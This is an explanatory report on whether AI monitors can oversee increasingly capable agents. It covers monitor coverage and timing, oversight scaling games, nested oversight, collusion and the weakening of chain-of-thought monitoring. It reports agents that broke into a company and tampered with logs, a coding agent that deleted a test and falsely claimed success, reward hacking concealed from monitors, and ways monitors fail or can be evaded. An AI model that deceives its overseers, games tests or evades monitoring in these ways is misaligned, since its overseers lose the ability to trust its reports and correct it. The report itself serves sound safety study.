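# Can AI monitors keep pace with the AI systems that competing developers build?

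## What is an AI monitor, and what does keeping pace require?

An AI monitor, or watchdog, is an AI system that examines another AI system's actions, reasoning or internal state and flags or stops harmful behaviour. Most of the systems being watched are agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's databases. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as they intended, so they watch it while it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is now common for the monitor to be a large language model, like the agent it watches, used alongside ordinary security software.

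A good monitor can still fail if a model gives it little evidence to examine. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Pace matters because AI agents now do much of the work of building the next AI models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether human oversight can keep up as automation speeds up that work. They propose new metrics because the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not answer the question.

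### Why people cannot do the watching alone

The clearest numbers come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the post's figures, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month.

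That is some 370 decisions a second, day and night. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, Anthropic would need more than 17,000 people doing nothing else, and ten seconds is very little time to read a change to a large program. So the company uses monitors to narrow down what people review. One monitor screens every action of these agents before it runs, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, so if the monitors misjudge a case, a person will probably never see it.

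Investigators face the same problem after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, said there was too much data to work out what had happened without AI, Inc. Russia reported. OpenAI is now spending more than $500,000 a day on using AI to sift 50 petabytes of records from recent incidents, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*.

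Speed also makes monitoring harder. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest unattended stretches of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These are the top one in a thousand, and the typical step lasts about 45 seconds. But an agent can do a great deal in 45 minutes, and the people who check its work afterwards don't get any faster. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

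Human ability may also limit oversight. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes them and raises equal doubts about giving the job to AI. It is debatable how soon their warning will hold for all such supervision, but a billion decisions a month is already too many for humans to review.

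### What a monitor can read, and when it can act

A monitor can only judge what it receives. Developers have four kinds of evidence to feed it:

- the agent's actions, meaning the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends;
- its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts;
- its internal state, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it works, which a small classifier called an activation probe can scan for patterns that researchers have linked to, say, deception;
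- network records, which list the outside machines that the agent's computer has contacted.

OpenAI uses all four. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes a system in which probes read the model's internal activity, a reviewer model examines the conversation and the chain of thought, and an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the result with network records.

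The choice of evidence matters even in an ordinary coding job. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. In one session, the agent had to update a program's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. The agent failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then announced with a green tick that the integration tests were converted. But it had plainly recorded the removal in its written reasoning. Zhang found severe cases of this kind of overselling in around 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in about as many.

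Someone who read only the announcement would think the job was finished. A monitor that reads actions would find the deletion among many other edits and would have to distinguish it from legitimate cleanup. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could read the admission directly. A probe might or might not detect something, depending on its training examples. Network records would be useless because everything happened inside the project's own files.

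Some evidence is also easier for the watched agent to alter. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had tried to tamper with their own activity records. If an agent can edit its own log, a monitor that relies on that log may get a false account of what the agent did. Inc. Russia reported that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed network logs than on AI monitors, partly because a malicious model might detect the monitor and deceive it.

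Monitors also differ in when they act. A monitor can hold an action until the evaluation is complete, as Anthropic's does on its main platform. Alternatively, it can review actions while the agent keeps working and raise an alarm some minutes later, or review the transcript after the work is over.

Holding every action for review gives the strongest protection against a single bad step, but it takes time and computing power. Good engineering can greatly reduce this overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe how Anthropic cut the overhead of a filter on its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. Later review has the advantage of making patterns visible. Roughly 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in,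 and according to Arora, none looked suspicious individually.

Any of these moments would be soon enough to catch the deleted test, because an engineer can restore the file the next morning. But no review can undo a data leak once other people have seen the data. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

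### Three requirements, all at once

Keeping pace therefore takes more than a cleverer monitor. A developer has to meet three requirements, and has to meet them for its frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at the time:

1. Recognition: given the evidence, the monitor flags harmful behaviour by the current frontier model, and not just the kinds of misbehaviour that older models showed.
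2. Coverage: the activity that could do serious harm actually passes through the monitor.
3. Timing: the alert reaches a person or system able to stop the harm while stopping it is still possible.

Google DeepMind's roadmap for its internal agents, as summarised by Diario TI, uses nearly the same list and measures monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) also separates coverage from capability, and adds trust because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Trust can count as part of recognition here, because a monitor that does not report a harm it has identified is no better than one that missed it.

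The requirements multiply. The chance that monitoring stops a given harmful act is

P(stopped) = P(monitor sees the act) × P(monitor flags it, if it sees it) × P(someone stops it in time, if the monitor flags it).

Suppose an agent starts copying a customer database to an outside server at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the copy takes ten minutes. The monitor covers everything the agent does and catches 95% of acts like this one, but staff don't read its alerts until Monday. The chance of stopping the copy is therefore 1 × 0.95 × 0, or zero. It would also be zero if the alarm were instant but the agent's traffic bypassed the monitor, or if the monitor had full coverage but classified the copying as a routine backup.

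Real systems have had faults like these. Outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach the people responsible only in working hours, and Anthropic was checking only a 0.2% sample of the traffic that contained the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, according to Diario TI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists four ways a monitor that reviews each proposed action can fail, as repeated in The Indian Express: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, the action may never reach the monitor, the action may evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear the action after the monitor flags it.

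A monitor becomes less effective over time if nobody updates it. It gets worse at recognizing misbehavior as the models it watches become more capable, and it covers less of what agents do as they spread to new tools and new parts of a company. The same delay in catching an agent also allows more harm as agents do more damage per minute.

### The monitor has to come first

Keeping pace also requires having an adequate monitor before the developer trains the watched system further or puts it to use, because a late monitor leaves a period without protection.

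That sentence includes training because much of training is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives a model tasks, often long ones with real tools, and rewards successful results. A model can do harm during this process, before any customer uses it. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor was already running, so people could investigate while the training run was still under way.

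OpenAI expanded its set of monitors after the break-in at Hugging Face, too late to help Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the expanded set, the monitors raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI was testing its monitors on a case it already knew about.

Even a constant lag in monitoring can leave new models without adequate monitors. Suppose an adequate monitor for each new model arrives three months after the model goes into use, and a new model comes out every six months. The newest model then runs without adequate monitoring half the time. If new models start to come every three months and the lag stays the same, the newest model never has an adequate monitor, even though monitoring research hasn't slowed down. The share of time the newest model lacks an adequate monitor is the lag divided by the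 interval between models, up to a maximum of one. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Faster development tends to make releases more frequent, though not necessarily in proportion.

This requirement may be too strict, because a developer could keep a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, until the monitor is ready. A sandbox can give the developer some time to build the monitor, provided that it holds. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a stronger objection, that developers should constrain agents instead of monitoring them, and answer that constraints only work against failures someone has predicted. That seems right, and the agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 support it.

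### Guardians, and a setting that is hard to control

The idea of using machines to monitor other machines predates the AI systems that need monitoring. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confining a very fast AI was impractical, because an AI that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. One response was to make the guards faster. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed an "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman system with worldwide surveillance powers that would hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better. In 2016 Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni proposed "AI Guardians", more modest programs that would check whether working systems such as self-driving cars obeyed the law and human values.

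The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "capability control" for methods that limit what an AI system can do rather than shape its goals. One capability control method was the tripwire, an automatic check that shuts a system down at the first sign of dangerous activity. Bostrom thought such methods could supplement getting the goals right but not replace it.

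Goertzel's AI nanny was meant to monitor the whole world, and Bostrom's tripwires were meant for a project monitoring its own AI. By contrast, AI development in 2026 is a hard-to-control setting, which means that four conditions hold together: several developers build systems that could do serious harm, they take unequal care, no common authority can make all of them monitor properly, and no one can recall some of the models.

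Monitoring practices differ between developers. METR has published outside reviews of monitoring at OpenAI (with Redwood Research) and at Anthropic, while Diario TI found no such review for Google DeepMind. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about Google DeepMind's monitoring, though it isn't necessarily worse. The existing outside checks are voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what the checkers see and publish, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn, because their developers have published the parameters, and anyone can run or alter a copy without monitoring. In May 2026 these models trailed the best closed models by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

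When developers compete, even an excellent monitor protects people only from its owner's systems, because it works on the owner's records and has no access to a rival's. Suppose four of five developers each run a 1% chance per year of a serious harm that their monitors fail to stop, while the fifth runs a 30% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 33%. If the four careful developers perfected their monitors and cut their risk to zero, the total would fall only to 30%.

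Potential victims can run their own monitors, but a company under attack by another developer's agent sees only what arrives over the network. It cannot read the agent's chain of thought or probe its internal state. Even when two companies' agents are negotiating or exchanging data, Arora told The Indian Express, neither company can see all of the activity, because half of it is on the other's systems.

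## How much weaker than the system it watches can a monitor be?

A monitor can be weaker than the system it watches and still be useful, just as a spell-checker can find a novelist's typing errors without being able to write a novel. But monitors tend to get worse at recognizing errors as the capability gap grows. Developers need to know how quickly this happens, because the model they trust as a monitor is often the weaker one, as it is at Anthropic.

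In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much weaker a monitor can be than the system it watches. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game for two sides. The Guard plays the monitor, and Houdini tries to get past it. Every game ends with a win for one side, so the researchers could set many Guards against many Houdinis and rate them all with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use. The Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. For a Guard rated E_G and a Houdini rated E_H, it is

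P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard's rating is 400 points lower, the exponent is one and its expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The expected score is 24% if the Guard is rated 200 points lower, and 1% if it is rated 800 points lower. The 400 in the formula is only a chess convention.

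Those are ratings in the game itself. What a developer usually knows is how capable a model is in general, so Engels and colleagues needed a link between the two. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then proposed that skill at any particular game follows general ability along a sloping line with a flat stretch, or plateau, at each end:

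- Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help. A bright toddler loses at chess just as surely as an average one.
- Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.
- Above g₂ there is nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however brilliant one of them is at other things.

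Guard's chances of winning depend heavily on the slope, α. Suppose Guard and Houdini sit on the same line, with Guard 400 points lower in general ability. If α is a quarter, Guard is only 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time. If α is two, Guard is 800 points behind and wins 1% of the time. In practice each side has its own line, because hiding something and finding it are different skills.

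The upper plateau helps monitors. If a developer can give a monitor a task that the monitor already does perfectly, such as checking whether an agent contacted an unapproved address, a much more capable agent gains nothing from its extra ability at that task. But detecting many harmful acts takes more than such simple checks.

Engels and colleagues tested the three-part line on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed a plateau at each end with a slope in between. The line fit the weaker models less well, possibly because Arena voters also reward answers they simply like.

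### Why the same gap gives such different results

The researchers then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer, who removes a player each night. Everyone talks and votes someone out each day. The villagers are the Guards and have little evidence except what the others say and how they vote.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A judge, in the role of Guard, then has to pick the true answer without seeing the source material.

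In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong answer for one chosen input. The Guard reads the program, makes five separate judgments about whether it contains a backdoor, and goes with the majority.

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building human-level AI. The company's AI tries to gain trust and escape, and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events over five simulated months and judges whether the AI escaped.

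| Game | As models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the developer bridged the gap with the best possible chain of intermediate monitors, a scheme explained below.

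Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. On a scale where guessing scores zero and perfect judgment scores 100, that is about 3. The other games' success rates are far lower, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins. The trend in Debate is encouraging, because more capable judges were right more often while better debaters were no harder to judge, at least on the main set of questions. On another of the four question sets, more capable judges did hardly any better.

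Wargames shows a similar trend and the worst result. More capable models were hardly better at escaping, but a weak Guard starts so far behind that even a favourable trend can't make up the difference over this range. A developer therefore has to know both the monitor's starting performance and how fast it improves.

In Backdoor Code, the pattern is reversed. Guards start ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. But Houdinis gain more from each increase in general ability, so they eventually overtake Guards. Stronger Houdinis more often produced an altered program that worked as intended. When Engels and colleagues counted only the working programs, the stronger models' alterations were no more likely to get past a Guard. The steep slope therefore mostly measures programming competence, which makes it less worrying for people who use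 AI to write software, and it should flatten once models almost always write working code. So the 10% may be too pessimistic, unless later models also get better at concealment, and these data don't show whether they will.

### Nested oversight: many small steps or a few large ones

If a monitor is too weak to check the frontier model directly, a developer can try to do it in stages, which is called nested oversight. A trusted model checks one that is somewhat stronger. If the stronger model passes, the developer treats it as trusted and uses it to check the next one, and so on up to the frontier model. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each stage.

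Smaller steps make each stage easier, but they also mean more stages at which something can go wrong. Engels and colleagues worked out the balance for a simple case in which one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and a the Guard's head start, meaning how many points a Guard outrates a Houdini of the same general ability. In each step the Houdini is D/n points more able than its Guard, less the head start, so

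P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n.

With a gap of 1,200 points and a head start of 600, a single step succeeds about 3% of the time. Two steps raise the chance to 25%, because each Guard now faces an evenly matched Houdini and both must win. Seven steps raise it to 57%. Beyond that, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps, and the chance of success falls to 42% at twenty steps. When the head start is large, the best chain has roughly one step for every 174 points of the gap.

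Without the head start, at a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the Guard is still the weaker side at each step and has to win twice. Nested oversight helps only when the task itself favours the monitor. Developers could aim for this condition when they design a monitoring task, but Backdoor Code shows that they can lose it as the gap grows. In that game, two steps work best at a middling gap, but a single step works better at a larger one because Houdini's slope is steeper.

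A chain in which each model monitors its successor can be much less reliable than its individual steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Real steps may not be independent. If the same circumstances make every step easy or every step hard, the whole chain can do better than 60%, up to 95% if all the steps succeed or fail together. But the calculation also optimistically assumes that a model that passes its own check will be a competent and honest monitor for the next, which passing one test doesn't establish. Even a perfectly well-behaved model may not recognise what its successor is doing.

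A developer would also have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. Suppose the chain fails with probability p each time, a new generation arrives every τ years, and one failure is permanent. Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after t years as (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a 5% chance of failure and a new generation every six months, that chance falls to one half in a little under seven years. If generations arrive every three months, with the same 5% chance of failure each time, it reaches one half in about three years and five months. For comparison, they cite an American requirement that aircraft have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

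### What the games leave out

These percentages are not reliable forecasts for today's systems. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest of their fourteen models was a version of GPT-4o. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines past the data and assuming no plateau.

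The lowest-rated model in the range, Llama 3.2 3B, is small enough to run on a laptop. If 274 points separate it from GPT-4o, then 400 points is a very large gap, and a developer who monitors this year's model with last year's may face a much smaller one. However, the Elo gap that matters for monitoring is the one in the dangerous task, and Arena ratings measure what people like in a conversation. Two models can be 30 points apart on Arena and much further apart in their ability to break into a server.

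The Houdinis also misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A model that learned to deceive during training might be better or worse at it. In Wargames, describing an escape to a narrator is very different from escaping.

Most of the simplifications so far could mislead in either direction, but the games also leave out several advantages of monitors. A monitor can spend an hour on an action that took the agent a second. It can read the agent's chain of thought, as long as that stays readable, and use activation probes to read the agent's internal state. It also gets many chances to catch a harmful project. If the project needs twenty separate actions, and the monitor has a 10% chance of recognising each one, it catches the project 88% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

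That advantage reverses if the developer lets agents carry on after they are caught. A monitor that stops 99% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of missing at least one in 300. A developer keeps the advantage of repeated chances by investigating at the first alarm instead of merely blocking the action and letting the agent try again.

Another advantage is that a monitor can run things twice. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied a case where this is decisive: an assistant that answers one customer and may leak another customer's data. Sometimes the reply alone gives the leak away, for example when it states a blood type as the delivery address. Sometimes a leaked reply looks exactly like a correct one. Xu proved a ceiling for any monitor that reads only the reply, however capable it is:

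balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on leaks and its accuracy on clean replies. TV measures how far leaked and clean replies can be told apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). When TV is 0, the ceiling on balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, however capable the monitor is. When TV is 1, a perfect score is possible, and a 20-line program achieved it, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Xu saw no sign that the more capable models came closer to the ceiling, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the shortfall.

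Then Xu gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two replies. Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 50.4% when the second run was only hypothetical. These were artificial tests by a single researcher, and nobody in them was trying to fool the monitor. A monitor that compared only the requested item also missed nearly all leaks elsewhere in the reply, while one that compared everything flagged three quarters of clean traffic. Still, the results suggest that some failures people would blame on a weak monitor happen because it wasn't given the right evidence and instructions, which a developer can fix without a better model.

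Several weak monitors together may also do what one can't. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a group of overseers scores each action that a stronger agent proposes. The more these scores differ from those for a safe default, such as doing nothing, the larger the penalty on the action. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution setting and subtracts the result from the action's value to the agent. The agent's favourite action goes ahead only if it still beats the alternatives. The system raises the caution setting after each bad outcome and lowers it slightly after each good one.

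Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a target the user picks. In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. The guarantee is less useful for serious harms. The system becomes more cautious only when a bad outcome is reported to it, so it doesn't adjust for harm that nobody notices. A low average rate also isn't enough if a single failure can't be undone.

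Other work extends the question to new settings. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) draws on the games to study negotiations between models of unequal ability, and examines whether the stronger side exploits the limits of its weaker supervisor. None of these extensions repeats the four original games with current models, so they don't show whether the slopes from 2025 still hold.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people without specialist knowledge to judge answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually right but not always. Simple forms of help gave no overall improvement, though in one of the two studies, showing people arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments that had more hopeful results, and found that the human judges had probably done well partly because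 they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, both for people at the bottom of a chain and for an old model that watches a new one.

### Is a more advanced AI beyond monitoring altogether?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks it is misguided to search for a tolerable gap between a monitor and the system it watches. In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the reverse, and that advanced AI is unmonitorable even when the monitor is itself an AI.

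Yampolskiy gives several reasons to doubt that a monitor can reliably watch a more capable system. Some abilities appear in a model without warning, and developers can't test for an ability they haven't thought of. Some complex systems behave in ways that no shortcut can predict, so a monitor would have to work through every step the system takes. A system might also cooperate until it is strong enough to stop, in which case its good record would prove nothing. If two agents run at very different speeds, the slower one can't usefully watch the faster. Yampolskiy doesn't think a smarter monitor would solve the problem either. People would struggle to understand or control it, so it would become a danger itself, and the two systems might drive each other to become ever more capable.

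How much weaker a monitor can be depends largely on what monitoring means. Yampolskiy defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities accurately before they appear, which is much harder than noticing a harmful act as it begins. A chess arbiter can't predict the world champion's next move but can easily see that a piece has moved illegally. Similarly, a monitor that could never have devised an agent's plan may still notice that the agent is copying a customer database to an outside server. Yampolskiy recommends trying scalable oversight and having AI systems monitor each other, so he evidently sees some value in imperfect monitoring. The games also suggest that the asymmetry is a matter of degree, since weaker Guards won some of the time.

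A monitor that checks a model's actions against rules may see every action and still miss a harm that nobody has thought to forbid. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strongest for new kinds of danger and for monitors far weaker than the systems they watch. It gives good reason to doubt any promise that a monitor will catch everything, but much less reason to doubt that it will catch a familiar harm.

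### Would the monitor take the other AI's side?

Everything so far assumes that the monitor is trying to do its job. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect sufficiently capable AIs to collude instead. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest and share it.

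Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs would gain little from reporting another system compared with what the systems could seize together. In their view, the temptation to collude would peak just as people were about to use their AIs' work to build a superintelligence on humanity's side, because misaligned AIs would never get another chance. They also ask anyone who proposes an AI monitor whether it is both smart enough to understand everything the watched system might try and limited enough that nobody has to worry about it betraying people.

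Developers can answer by choosing the limited monitor and making up for its weakness with time, probes and repeated runs. This works only while the gap in ability is small enough for those aids to close. Yampolskiy's objection is a reason to make monitors stronger, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is a reason to keep them weak. Some range of ability may well satisfy both today. The main disagreement is over whether that range will still exist as frontier models improve, and nobody has measured its limits.

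Developers can also design monitors in ways that make collusion harder. A monitor that sees one transcript at a time, keeps no memory and returns only a score has little opportunity to bargain with the system it watches. Developers can also plant known cases of harmful behaviour among the transcripts and check whether the monitor reports them, although a capable monitor might recognise the test. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that models may not need to bargain openly, and they point to evidence that separately trained models can already pass each other messages that people don't notice.

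Using several overseers helps if at least one stays honest. In Overman and Bayati's system, a single overseer's objection is enough to penalize an action. But if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the safe default, the penalty is zero, however high the caution setting.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together on an attack. That makes collusion among AIs more plausible, but agents working on a shared task are very different from a monitor that chooses to cover for them. The argument that monitors will collude also depends on AIs having lasting goals that conflict with people's and being able to act on those goals together. It is a stronger argument against relying on AI monitors indefinitely than against using them in 2026.

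### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Two AIs can fail together without colluding, because they may have the same blind spots. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, makes the general point that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two good models agree often just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The researchers started from a measure that subtracts this expected overlap:

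similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for each model's confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They first asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

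Then they compared 130 models in groups of similar ability, counting only pairs from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. A competitor's model may therefore have the same blind spots as the model it monitors, making it a less independent monitor than a developer might hope. Monitors that developers build from their own models, as many do, may be even more similar to the models they watch.

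All this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models now well behind the frontier. Goel and colleagues show a correlation and don't claim to know its cause. Models that get the same chemistry question wrong also won't necessarily miss the same act of sabotage. In a small example closer to monitoring, two frontier models checked an early version of Xu's test and approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple statistical check then revealed a bias that both had missed, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

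Shared mistakes matter most when a developer adds a second monitor as a backup. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both, and if they miss exactly the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. The same problem undermines the earlier hope that a monitor will catch a twenty-step project because it gets repeated chances. A monitor that can't interpret the work may miss all twenty steps for the same reason. A developer can measure how much protection a backup adds by running both monitors on the same known cases and counting the ones that both miss. If there are many, a less capable monitor of a different kind, such as a probe or a short program that checks one fixed rule, may be a better backup than another frontier model.

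## Are newer models harder to monitor?

At least one newer model is harder to monitor, according to its developer's own evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a drop in monitorability since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most important facts about the launch. The drop mainly affects the chain of thought, which has helped weak monitors watch strong models more than any other evidence has.

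### Why monitors came to depend on written reasoning

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing its next piece of text. On a hard problem, it gets around this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, much as a person uses scrap paper for long division. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, considers this lucky because the steps are in ordinary language. Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, added that models struggled to keep things out of their reasoning even when told to.

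Baker, Huizinga and colleagues searched models' written reasoning for reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They found that a monitor with access to the reasoning could do far better than one limited to actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it monitored, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. The capability gap matters less here because a plain admission of cheating takes little skill to understand.

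Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) why a model might write down a plan to cheat. OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning but doesn't supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its intentions there.

Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests. It writes, "I can't fix this, so I'll make the test pass whatever happens," and does so. The grader checks only whether the tests pass, so it wrongly gives full marks. But a monitor can still find the sentence the model wrote.

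If the developer also penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can improve its score by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. The second is often easier, since the model still gets the reward for cheating. The reasoning looks clean in both cases, so the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating.

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the model to make its thoughts presentable. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI recommended more work on chain-of-thought monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour.

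### Three reasons the reasoning tells monitors less

Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought monitoring is still OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, but he gives three reasons why the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

One difficulty is that agents now mix reasoning with communication. Between reasoning steps, an agent writes to people, passes notes to other agents and sends commands to tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to separate the text they may grade in training from the text they must leave ungraded.

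Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI measures this with more than 13,000 tasks that pair an exam question with a harmless instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise a plan in its reasoning either. Earlier models did very badly on these tasks, which OpenAI reported as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

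Astra does much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In separate tests by AISI, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, but the control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

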